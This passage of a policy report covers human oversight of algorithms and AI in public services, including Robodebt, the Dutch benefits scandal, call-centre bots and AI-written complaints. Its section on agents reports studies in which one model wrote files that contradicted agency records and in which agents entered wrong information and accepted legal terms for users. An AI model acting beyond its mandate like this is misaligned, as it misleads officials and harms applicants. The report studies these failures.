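The workers also used their own judgment. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. They must have learned something from the call or the family's records that the score did not reflect.

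They were worse at correcting scores that were too high. When an error put a family in the top band, workers still investigated 57 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for all families shown in that band. Further down the scale, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones, possibly because the fault hid parts of a family's history that a worker could find in the file, whereas an inflated score leaves no such gap to notice. Hotline workers also have good reason to fear a missed case more than a needless visit, although a family investigated without cause may weigh those errors differently.

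Overall, the tool seems to have helped. The share of investigations that ended without the county opening a case or connecting the report to an open one fell from 63 percent before the launch to 56 percent afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, and the county's own staff decide which families to accept, so this is not an independent measure of harm to children. De-Arteaga and colleagues give some of the credit to workers' access to the original records and their experience of judging cases before the score existed. Workers hired after 2016 would have had only the access to records.

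### Who follows the machine

In experiments, people have shown less blind obedience to algorithms than the term "automation bias" suggests, and in some cases more prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three such experiments in the Netherlands and published the results in 2023. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. This doesn't rule out overreliance on algorithms, because people can rely too much on both.

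The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. If reviewers behave like this, human review can lead to discriminatory decisions even when the system is neutral.

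The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials had treated parents with foreign backgrounds as likely fraudsters. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may decline as memories of the scandal fade.

American courts show the same risk with real defendants. In Kentucky, judges more often overrode a low or moderate risk rating when the defendant was black, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. Police follow bad advice even when they are free to ignore it, while judges often ignore advice and typically make worse decisions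 as a result. Allegheny County is a partial counterexample, perhaps because its workers could check the facts.

Whether reviewers catch an error may also depend on its direction. PsyPost reports an experiment in which teachers corrected overly generous grades equally well whether they thought a person or a computer had made the mistake. When a grade was too harsh, they deferred more to the computer than to a person. Call workers in Allegheny County were likewise better at catching risk scores that were too low. In both settings, the errors that survived review tended to go against the person being judged, though two such different cases do not establish a rule.

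### Chatbot advice to caseworkers

Language models give written advice, with reasons, on almost any rule a caseworker asks about. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how such advice affects accuracy. The participants were 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. They advise applicants but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether someone can deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. The questions were based on real mistakes by government staff.

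The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance. Some caseworkers received none, and the rest received them from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 percent.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Number of caseworkers | Average share of questions they answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

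Even a mediocre chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its wrong suggestions made them less accurate. On the questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38 percent without help, and the wrong suggestion roughly halved it. The effect was largest on easy questions, which three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut that share by about two-thirds.

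Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly, a levelling-off that Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers both accepted bad advice and rejected good advice because their opinions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They therefore followed it about as often when it was bad as when it was excellent.

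This result casts doubt on human review as a safeguard. Caseworkers who saw the best chatbots' suggestions would have scored over 95 percent if they had copied them, but using their own judgement lowered their scores by about 20 points. The test made their judgement look worse than it is, because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, more than a third failed an attention check, and about half the questions were unlike their daily work. But real caseworkers are also busy, and answering without the manual is not so different from answering while a client waits. The suggestions also made little difference to speed, as the median answer took 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

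Nava, a company that builds software for public services, developed a real chatbot for these caseworkers. It answered 85 percent of the study's questions correctly, and 76 percent of a sample when it had to answer in its own words. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County. About 65 percent of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 questions each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. At that rate, even a large gain in accuracy would reach few clients.

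Many public employees do not have a chatbot that anyone has tested on the rules they apply. Esnaashari and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate in the public sector, mostly because individuals have adopted them. Current models would very likely outperform Nava's 2025 chatbot on the same questions. But an official who uses one privately still does not know how often it is wrong about housing benefit, and the Los Angeles results suggest that the official will not learn this by using it.

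### Fifty wrong recommendations

The value of a legal right to human review depends on how many errors reviewers catch and how many they add. If a hypothetical system made 1,000 recommendations and 50 were wrong, reviewers who caught 60 percent of the errors would miss 20, while hurried reviewers who caught 30 percent would miss 35.

But reviewers also change correct recommendations, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did. If each group wrongly changes 2 percent of the 950 correct recommendations, each makes 19 wrong changes.

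| | No review | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations let through | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly changed | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 50 | 39 | 54 |

On these assumptions, hurried review is worse than no review, although the agency can truthfully tell an applicant that a person looked at the case. A manager would struggle to see the problem from the usual statistics, which show that careful reviewers change 49 recommendations in 1,000 and hurried reviewers change 34, but not how many of those changes were improvements.

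If careful review takes 12 minutes a case and hurried review takes 4, reviewing 1,000 cases carefully takes about 133 extra hours, or nearly nine hours for each of the 15 wrong decisions it prevents. That is far too long to spend preventing one wrong parking fine, but very little time to spend preventing a wrong decision about whether a child goes into care. An agency that has promised to save those hours may hurry the review of both kinds of case.

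If a better system makes only 1 percent of its recommendations wrongly, even hurried reviewers let through just 7 errors. The larger problem is then the 2 percent of good decisions that reviewers wrongly change, which is a reasonable argument for leaving some routine decisions to software.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most human checking. From 2015, the welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the income people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax office records. Entitlement depended on income each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for a longer period. If people did not supply better information, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

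Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, then loses his job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, his income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore records A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight he claimed, and he has to prove otherwise or repay. To prove it, he may need payslips from an employer that closed years ago.

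At its height, Robodebt generated about 20,000 discrepancies a week, roughly as many as staff had previously examined in a year. In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving the settlement of a class action found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from around 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission later investigated the scheme and heard evidence from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

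Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, warned managers, and in 2017 the head of the department, that the system was raising debts against people who did not owe them. The royal commission's July 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that leaders had failed to act on such warnings. Members of the appeals tribunal also ruled against averaging in individual cases. Centrelink accepted those rulings without appealing, so no higher court examined the method, and Centrelink kept applying it to everyone else.

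Robodebt therefore had skilled staff, at least one official willing to object, and a working right of appeal, but none of these could stop the software. The government suspended averaging in November 2019 and refunded the money. In September 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, and a year later the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

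### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, officials made most of the decisions themselves. Parents received the benefit in advance, and the tax authority checked their claims later. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it demanded back the whole amount, often tens of thousands of euros, from parents who had made small mistakes or could not document their own contribution. It treated many of them as fraudsters without evidence. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

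From 2013, a risk model helped to choose which applicants to suspect by scoring their applications, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official manually checked the applications with the highest scores but did not learn why the model had picked them. Without that information, an official can hardly tell a good reason for suspicion from a bad one. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

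The harshest part came from the law and from how officials and the highest administrative court interpreted it. Both held that a parent who failed to prove part of the cost lost the whole benefit, and the court changed its position only in October 2019. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards one large group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented injustice), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month, and in late 2024 Palmen became the state secretary in charge of compensation.

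Many people handled these files, so the scandal is not a warning about machines alone. Discretion did not protect parents, because officials believed they had none or used it against people they already suspected. The Netherlands has since added a hardship clause to the benefits law, much as Bovens and Zouridis had proposed in 2002, and set up a public register of government algorithms.

Neither scandal involved generative AI. Robodebt's central error was simple arithmetic, and the Dutch model sorted applications by risk. A language model might have detected from a letter that the Australian claimant had lost his job halfway through the year, but it might also have generated 20,000 polite and persuasive debt demands a week.

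### Where automation treated people better

Automation has also made decisions fairer. De Boer and Raaphorst cite studies in which decisions depended less on who people were after automation, which made outcomes less unequal. In one case, software replaced school principals in assigning pupils to morning or afternoon classes. In another, unemployment offices collected information from claimants by telephone instead of face to face, so officials presumably no longer saw things about the claimants that should not have mattered.

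After the score's launch in Allegheny County, workers investigated slightly fewer reports about black children and slightly more about white children. The score did not widen the gap between the two groups, although many had feared it would.

Long delays in deciding cases can also be unjust. As of 2017, injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a final answer on disability appeals, and an estimated 7 percent died before receiving one. An official's careful attention is of little use to people who die before their case reaches that official. Since 2015, Austria has paid many new parents family allowance without an application, because the tax office can establish their entitlement from the birth register and other records.

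Austria's family payments and Robodebt both relied on matching government records. The important difference may be who bears the cost of a mistake. If Austria's software pays the wrong family, the state has overspent and an official can correct the error later. If it misses an eligible family, the parents can still apply. Under Robodebt, people with little money bore the cost of mistakes and were asked to correct them. This suggests a rough rule that software can approve payments on its own, but a person should decide on refusals and demands for money. The rule has limits, because recovering an overpayment years later can also be cruel, as Dutch parents found.

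### Agents that read the file

AI systems now do some of the design work as well. That work includes deciding what a risk score should predict, which is easy to get wrong. Allegheny County's model predicted whether a child would enter care or become the subject of another report, which is not quite the same as whether the child would suffer harm. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested five recent models by having each build a child welfare risk model 30 times. Without a hint about the target, GPT-6 Astra acknowledged the issue in 28 attempts but aimed at the intended target in none, while Claude Opus 5.5 aimed at it in 24. When researchers supplied context, all five models succeeded every time. An agency that understands its problem can therefore get good work from these systems, but one that has already cut the staff with that understanding may not know what context to supply.

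AI agents can act on a case as well as advise on it. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, simulated what happens when public employees give agents vague instructions. They built folders of realistic records for four settings: a city dividing up a public budget, a hospital planning its wards, a college compiling its courses, and an authority monitoring its rivers. Each folder contained unresolved problems, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data. Ten models worked through the folders 2,400 times, under instructions ranging from "Do what you want" to a specific request for a summary.

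With open-ended instructions, the agents read the records in 97 percent of runs but produced something, or set themselves a task, in only 19 percent. When they had to write a summary, 86 percent of runs produced something, yet only half of them opened the main records. Pointing the agents to the files and asking them to see what needed doing changed little for most models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dealt with at least one outstanding matter in 87 percent of runs and, in 35 percent, wrote a file that contradicted the records.

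The inactivity should be judged charitably. In about a third of open-ended runs the agent said it needed an instruction, but the simulation gave it no way to ask for one. A new clerk would be right to leave a hospital's staffing plan alone until someone explained the job. The models were also older or smaller, and today's best agents complete long tasks far more reliably. The errors are more worrying, because the most active agent was also the only one to contradict the records in that test. A newer agent may make fewer mistakes in each file but still add more of them to an agency's records, because it does much more work.

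Propel's *Can AI agents help people apply for SNAP?* describes an informal test of AI agents used by applicants for food stamps. Agents found the right website, uploaded documents and noticed discrepancies in the application. They also entered wrong information and accepted legal terms on the user's behalf. An official who receives a form completed this way cannot tell which answers came from the person who signed it.

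Errors also accumulate over several steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 96 cases in 1,000 will contain at least one mistake. A reviewer given only the final letter would have to retrace the income data, the rule and the calculation to find the mistake, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

Public bodies do not yet seem ready to supervise AI agents. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials at German federal, state and municipal agencies. At these agencies, separate units for data protection, security and accessibility approve or veto projects when they start or change. Some project teams described the relationship as adversarial and scaled back their plans before the units saw them. Few agencies treated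 oversight as continuing after approval. Approval without further oversight works tolerably for software that does the same thing every day, but an agent can handle each case differently.

The six interviewees were all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, so they cannot represent German government as a whole. But the mismatch they describe follows from how agencies organise approval, so it probably exists elsewhere. Schmitz and colleagues recommend keeping some central control but moving much of the oversight to the departments that use the agents, where staff know what a wrong decision looks like. However, the interviewees also said that colleagues outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw supervising imperfect tools as one more burden. Those colleagues would become the reviewers, and if they have to hurry, they will miss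 errors, as the reviewers who let 35 through did.

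## Chatbots and phone agents as the first contact

People have to reach an office before an official can judge their case. Some agencies now use software for this first contact, either a chatbot on a website or a phone agent that talks to callers. The software may answer a simple question at midnight without a queue, but it may be one more obstacle for people with unusual problems.

### What happens to a call

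Suppose a widow calls because her benefit has stopped. The phone agent greets her, converts her reply into text and matches it to one of the types of request it covers. If she only wants to know a rule, the agency does not need to know who she is. For anything about her own account, the software or an employee must first check her identity, perhaps by asking about an old tax return or sending a code to her phone. The software then answers her question, carries out a simple task such as ordering a replacement card, or puts her in the queue to speak to an employee.

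Older chatbots pick from answers that staff wrote in advance. Newer ones search the agency's guidance for relevant passages and use a language model to write a reply. They handle unexpected wording better but can give a wrong answer even when the guidance is correct. Neither kind can tell a person why their payment stopped unless the agency has connected the chatbot to their record.

Requests that fit no category cause some of the oddest failures. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article by AARP, the American organisation for older people, covers the phone bot at the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. One caller asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, and the bot replied with information about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. Other callers found that it hung up once it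 had classed their question as answered.

AARP also made about 25 calls of its own. When its caller asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot twice gave the address of the agency's website. The calls were not a scientific test. A lawyer whose clients had struggled with the bot told AARP that it had improved dramatically since its launch. KFF Health News reports complaints of canned, unrelated replies.

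Identity checks can also shut people out. Canadian auditors listened to a recorded call in which a 90-year-old could not find the right answers to the identity questions, and after nine minutes the employee remarked that it was "taking too long". Checks using a code sent to the caller's phone took two minutes on average, compared with five for questions, but callers need a working phone number on file to receive a code.

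### Forty percent fewer calls, twenty percent less work

Suppose an agency's call-centre staff answer 100,000 calls a month averaging ten minutes each, or a million minutes of work. A bot then takes over 40,000 calls that used to take staff five minutes each, saving them 200,000 minutes. Staff now answer 40 percent fewer calls but have only 20 percent less work. The remaining 60,000 calls take 800,000 minutes, an average of 13 minutes and 20 seconds each.

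A manager who counts calls would conclude that the agency needs 60 staff, when it needs 80. With 60, it can answer only 45,000 of the remaining calls. The other 15,000 callers, a quarter of those who still need a person, don't get through. Many will call again, and the manager may mistake these repeat calls for a rise in demand.

Even the 20 percent is optimistic, because it assumes that the bot settles every call it takes. If a fifth of the bot's callers ring back and each need ten minutes with a person, the work falls by only 12 percent. Bolton and Ainsley (2026), who advise government at the consultancy Baringa, argue in *Government may need to rethink its search area* that automating contact with the public brings less improvement than departments expect, and that savings will more likely come from back-office work.

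The job changes for the staff who remain. Someone who spends 400 minutes a day on calls used to take 40 and now takes 30. If one call in ten was distressing and the bot handles none of those, this employee's distressing calls rise from four a day to five, while ordinary calls fall from 36 to 25. Some staff might welcome this because they took the job to help people and would spend more of the day on callers who need help. Others will miss the easy calls that gave them a rest.

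How bots affect call-centre employees and callers depends largely on whether managers change their targets. At the Canada Revenue Agency, 45 percent of a call-centre employee's performance score came from keeping to schedule and from the length of calls, and 9 percent came from giving accurate and complete answers. If an agency keeps a ten-minute target after a bot has taken the short calls, good employees will look slow and be under pressure to hurry the callers with the hardest problems.

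### Canada's 8.6 million deflected calls

The Canadian figures come from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). In autumn 2024 the agency reintroduced "call deflection", which sends callers to automated self-service with no option to speak to a person.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 24.8 million | 32.2 million |
| Calls that staff answered | 12.5 million | 10.4 million |
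| Calls deflected to self-service | 1.4 million | 8.6 million |
| Average wait for a person | 15 min 11 s | 31 min 2 s |
| Share answered within 15 minutes | 49% | 18% |
| Average time staff spent on a call | 16 min 9 s | 16 min 12 s |

Depersonalisation here came mainly from the agency preventing millions of calls from reaching a person, and had little to do with how well a machine talked. Many of those calls may have come from the same people trying again. The agency also had fewer staff to answer the calls that did get through. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, the number of staff fell from 7,782 in 2022–23 to 4,547 two years later. The agency has met its target for answering calls only once since 2019, in 2022–23.

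The last row of the table provides a check on the example of the 100,000 calls. The average length of the remaining calls hardly changed, though it should have risen if self-service had taken mainly the short ones. Deflection therefore probably turned away hard questions along with easy ones. Calls had lengthened from about 10 minutes to 16 since 2019–20, which is consistent with software removing the short ones, but the auditors did not attribute this to automation.

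Self-service also created work for staff. In a sample of recorded calls about people's own accounts, 45 percent of the questions were about problems with the agency's online portal, which is partly intended to reduce the need to call.

The agency reported that 77 percent of callers were satisfied, but it surveyed fewer than 2 percent of the callers who reached a person and none of those who didn't. Complaints about the service rose by 145 percent over three years.

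### How long Americans wait

The Social Security Administration's record is better, though its best-known figure overstates the improvement. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) found that the agency's published numbers were accurate and that its phone service improved in the year to September 2025. The agency served 68 million callers that year, 65 percent more than the year before.

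The headline figure for phone waits is usually the "average speed of answer", which counts a caller who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. If three out of four callers accept a callback and the fourth holds for 28 minutes, the agency reports an average of seven minutes.

| Average wait | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
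| Callers who stayed on hold | 51 min | 1 h 40 min | 19 min |
| Callers who accepted a callback | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 2 min |

Phone waits at the Social Security Administration (SSA) fell by every measure. But *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) says the agency's leaders used "wait time" and "speed of answer" interchangeably. In June 2025 the published figure was 13.3 minutes, while people who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes. AARP reports that the average had fallen to four minutes by June 2026, again without counting callbacks.

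The averages also leave out about 25 million calls that ended without any service. Some people hung up, some got a message that the lines were full, and others missed the callback. The system cancelled any callback that staff had not made by the end of the day.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the bot. It answers 74 common questions, and automation went from handling about 300,000 calls a month to almost 2.9 million, which surely relieved the queue. But in July 2025 the agency also began moving about 1,000 local office employees a day onto the national phone line, and the speed of answer improved from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 that month. Those employees do no local office work on the days they answer the national line. Managers said this had caused no major problems, but the inspector general did not check.

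It is also unclear how many callers the bot helped. Staff answered or called back about 33 million of the 68 million people the agency counts as served, so automation must account for roughly half, and that half may include callers who gave up on the bot. In a post-call survey, 87 percent of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue at the first contact, but people who dealt only with automation could not take part.

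Reaching a person quickly also helps less if that person cannot deal with the caller's case. In *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a June survey of people who represent claimants, an advocate in Vermont wrote that clients now reached staff from other offices who said they could not assist. Callers have to explain their case again on each further call. DREDF, an American disability rights organisation, wants callers to have the right to hold for the office they rang instead of being rerouted automatically.

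### Who gives the right answer

Human staff can be unreliable on general tax questions. When auditors from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada called the Canada Revenue Agency with general questions, staff accurately answered only 17 percent of those about individual taxes and just over half of those about benefits and business taxes. The agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two of six questions correctly, while publicly available AI tools answered five. Six questions are too few to rank the tools, but the results give no reason to prefer a person for questions about general tax rules.

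CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) explains that the auditors tested a scripted version of the Charlie chatbot. The agency replaced it with a generative version that November and reported about 90 percent accuracy in pre-release tests, according to Particle.news.

Staff did far better when callers asked about their own accounts. In a sample of recorded calls, they accurately answered 93 percent of such questions about individual taxes and 98 percent about benefits, but only 71 percent about business taxes. This suggests dividing the work so that software explains the rules and staff handle individual cases. But only about a fifth of the calls that Canadian staff answer are general enquiries, so even an accurate chatbot cannot help with most calls unless it has access to accounts.

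Britain's GOV.UK Chat has the same limit. It writes answers from about 80,000 pages of official guidance and cannot see anyone's records. In the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its developers reported results from two trials with more than 10,000 users. Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest test to 90 percent, and the chatbot answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent applies only to the questions it answered, then of every 100 questions within its scope, about 79 got an accurate reply, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 none. The assessors were fairly strict, and many of the inaccurate replies covered only part of the question.

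The chatbot cannot yet pass anyone to an employee, although some people in the trials wanted an adviser who could see their details. The Government Digital Service (2026) released it in the GOV.UK app that May, and Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reported that the app had 563,000 registered users. People have to opt in, and the phone lines remain open, so for now it is an additional way to get help.

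An outside test shows how a chatbot's error might harm someone. For *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, asked the chatbot common questions. It dealt well with whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filling in a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would arise, when a large bill was possible. It also said a pensioner with a £33,000 pension could keep their winter fuel payment, which was right only if they had little other income. The chatbot mentioned that condition further down in its answer.

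A good adviser would have asked about other income before answering. Users who don't know that other income matters won't mention it, and they may stop reading at "No". LITRG advises people to take screenshots of the answers and points out that taxpayers remain responsible for following the rules. Nobody at the agency is accountable for a chatbot's mistake the way an official is for a decision. The human phone line was not much better on this point. Canadian auditors found that when the agency's own reviewers noticed an employee had misinformed a caller, nobody corrected the mistake.

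### When people want a person

GOV.UK Chat's users liked the clear steps and links, and some said it had saved them a phone call. In a survey after the app trial, 73 percent found it useful and 64 percent were satisfied, but those figures appear to come from only 45 responses. The average answer took 10.7 seconds, and satisfaction rose when the researchers simulated faster answers. People with a factual question seem to want a quick answer, and few would choose to wait on hold for half an hour to speak to a person.

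Benefit claimants may find a machine less embarrassing to deal with than an official. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people answered questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person did. Some claimants are ashamed of their spelling or of not knowing what to do, so a machine that they can ask the same thing four times, in their own language, could help them more than a hurried official. But the experiment did not involve an agency that could stop anyone's money, and claimants may be more guarded with a chatbot run by one that can.

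Other people need someone to help them work out what to ask, so software that begins by asking what they want suits them poorly. Kristen Dama, the lawyer who told AARP that the bot had improved, works for a legal aid organisation in Philadelphia. Many of its clients have mental health or cognitive problems, and Dama said they need a trained person who can help them get to the point.

Some people cannot use digital channels at all. Amnesty International's 2025 report *Too Much Technology, Not Enough Empathy* drew on research with 783 people about the digital systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. It describes barriers of literacy, language, cost and disability. One claimant could not open the letters the department sent to her phone, and said "I haven't got an iPad. I can't afford an iPad." In earlier Amnesty research, 52 percent of 416 claimants rated access to social security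 as difficult or very difficult.

Amnesty campaigns against these systems, and its findings concern online forms and accounts more than chatbots. It also criticises long phone waits, which better automation could shorten. An agency could keep its chatbots and still meet Amnesty's main demand, that digital systems should never be compulsory and that everyone should have an equally good alternative. That alternative would need to serve many people. In a 2023 DWP survey of 7,998 customers, 84 percent used the internet and about one in six did not.

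None of this research asked a representative group of people to choose between a person and a machine for the same task. Agencies could learn a lot by telling callers the true wait for each and recording which they choose. Their choices would probably depend as much on the problem as on the caller. Someone who prefers a bot for checking opening hours may want a person when a payment has stopped.

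### Complaints that AI helps to write

The public can also use AI tools, and people who once gave up on an appeal because they couldn't face the paperwork can now have a chatbot draft it in minutes. In Australia, the National Justice Project, a legal charity, built a platform called Hear Me Out that finds the right complaints body and helps people write to it. According to *The Moving Frontier* (2026), the platform helped with more than 400 complaints in a six-month pilot, a third of them about police, legal, human rights and discrimination issues.

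Such letters can add up to a surge that the office receiving them lacks the staff to handle. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched for such surges in 12 countries and found 84 potential cases in 11 of them. They included a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source had blamed AI. An official had done so in 58 cases.

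Those rules excluded more than 95 percent of the services Schmitz and colleagues considered, but they rely on officials being right about the cause. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the volume began to rise before ChatGPT existed. The researchers therefore make no claim about how much of the increase AI caused. The cases do show that officials in many places believe they face the same problem.

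Nine in ten of the 84 cases involved longer or more complicated requests, and six in ten involved a greater number of requests. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attributed a 55 percent rise in court cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters were more than 4,000 pages long. There is no evidence that these claimants win more often. Most people in the 84 cases seem to have acted in good faith, but a few did not, such as Brazilians who tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

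American court records show a similar change in the text of complaints. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints that people filed in federal courts without a lawyer. Among free-text complaints, those the researchers flagged as probably AI-written had a median density of legal citations 51 percent higher than those filed before the AI tools were available. A judge has to check those citations whether or not they help the case. On standard forms, the flagged complaints contained fewer citations than the others, perhaps because a form leaves less room for them.

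This extra work falls on the agencies that hope to manage with fewer staff. In a Straits Times article, ING economist Marieke Blom said that AI can reduce the number of government workers but can also create new needs when institutions are "bombarded by complaints". Plans to shrink the workforce with the help of AI, such as the Dutch one, have to allow for both effects.

### What a fee keeps out

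The quickest way to stop a surge in requests is to make applying harder. Governments had already done so in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation on energy. Such measures need little preparation, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to reduce the number of requests.

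Fees are poor at separating genuine claims from weak ones. Suppose an agency charges €30 to contest a decision. A woman whom it has underpaid by €40 has an even chance of proving it, so her appeal is worth €20 on average and she drops it. A man with a 1 percent chance of winning €10,000 has an appeal worth €100 on average, so he goes ahead. The fee has kept out the better claim because the sum in dispute was small. It is also harder on someone who has to take the €30 from this week's food money than on a company that files claims for profit.

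Other barriers exclude different people. Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, needed to change her bank details but could not reach anyone by phone and was locked out of her online account. AARP reports that the nearest Social Security office she could visit was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away, and that it took a senator's staff to solve the problem. Requiring people to appear in person would prevent a chatbot from filing a thousand claims, but it would also exclude Taylor. A limit on requests per sender could also block a charity that writes for its clients.

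A surge may even consist largely of people claiming benefits they are legally entitled to. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions sets benefit budgets by how many people have claimed in the past, so it spends less when entitled people don't claim. If AI helps them to claim, the department has a larger bill and a longer queue, but it would be odd to call their claims abuse.

Governments can also add capacity instead of reducing demand. In 21 cases they had introduced AI tools, for instance to sort public comments or detect fake medical certificates. Such tools help with volume, but an agency may end up using software to summarise long text that a claimant produced with a chatbot, and an official could miss the one detail specific to that claimant. Shorter forms would reduce the reading, but would again leave no place for unusual facts. An agency could keep one short free-text field for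 these facts and make sure that a person reads it.

Schmitz and colleagues also recommend digital identity checks for the most exposed services. These checks make it easier to limit repeat filings and to pre-fill forms with what the government already knows, although people like the 90-year-old caller in Canada would still need another way in. Where records are good enough, an agency can pay without an application, as Austria does with family allowance, which leaves no form for a chatbot to fill in. Changes this large can take years, so a government that doesn't start until the surge arrives will probably have little to use except fees and restrictions.

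## How staff can lose skills or fail to gain them

Human review works only if the reviewer could have done much of the task herself. To check a drafted refusal of benefit, an official has to know which facts matter, which rule applies and what the draft has left out, and she would need the same knowledge to write the refusal. After several years of AI drafting, an agency may find that few of its reviewers have this knowledge.

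Experienced staff can lose a skill because they stop using it, new staff may never learn it, and managers may redesign the job so that it seems to need less skill.

### Disuse, missed learning and redesigned jobs

Skill loss through disuse is the easiest problem to notice. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, each decision to hand a task to AI may be sensible, but together these decisions erode the skill. A later test can reveal the decline because the person once performed well, and doing the task again should in principle reverse it. A beginner who never learned the skill has no earlier performance for comparison. Her supervisor sees good drafts from the first week and may never find out that she could not have written them without AI.

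Harry Braverman, an American metalworker who became a publisher, wrote the classic account of redesigned jobs, *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. They gather what skilled workers know, hand it to a planning department, and split the remaining work into simple steps for people who are cheaper to hire and easier to replace. Technology does not force them to do this. Machinists could have learned to program automatic machine tools, but employers often gave the programming to office staff and left the machinists to tend the machines. Braverman thought clerical work was being divided in the same way.

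The Dutch student grants office, with its software designers and typists, fits this account closely. But Braverman's critics objected that he romanticised craft work and that new technology also creates skilled jobs. An Austrian case in the OECD's *Building an AI-ready workforce* supports them. An AI tool took over simple, routine social security claims, which left caseworkers with mostly complex ones, and they felt their work had become harder. The job required more skill, but a newcomer would no longer get the simple claims that beginners usually learn on.

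An experienced official who is out of practice can still recognise a good decision, and may only need more time to review one. Someone who never learned the work can check that a draft reads well and has the right dates, but will struggle to spot faulty reasoning. If managers have redesigned the job around the AI tool, the reviewer may also lack the time and authority to object.

Staff who review an AI's work need some parts of the old skill more than others. For programmers, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, give more weight to finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it than to remembering exact syntax. By analogy, a caseworker could safely forget how to lay out a decision letter but would still need to know how to find errors in one.

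### Doctors who worked with and without AI

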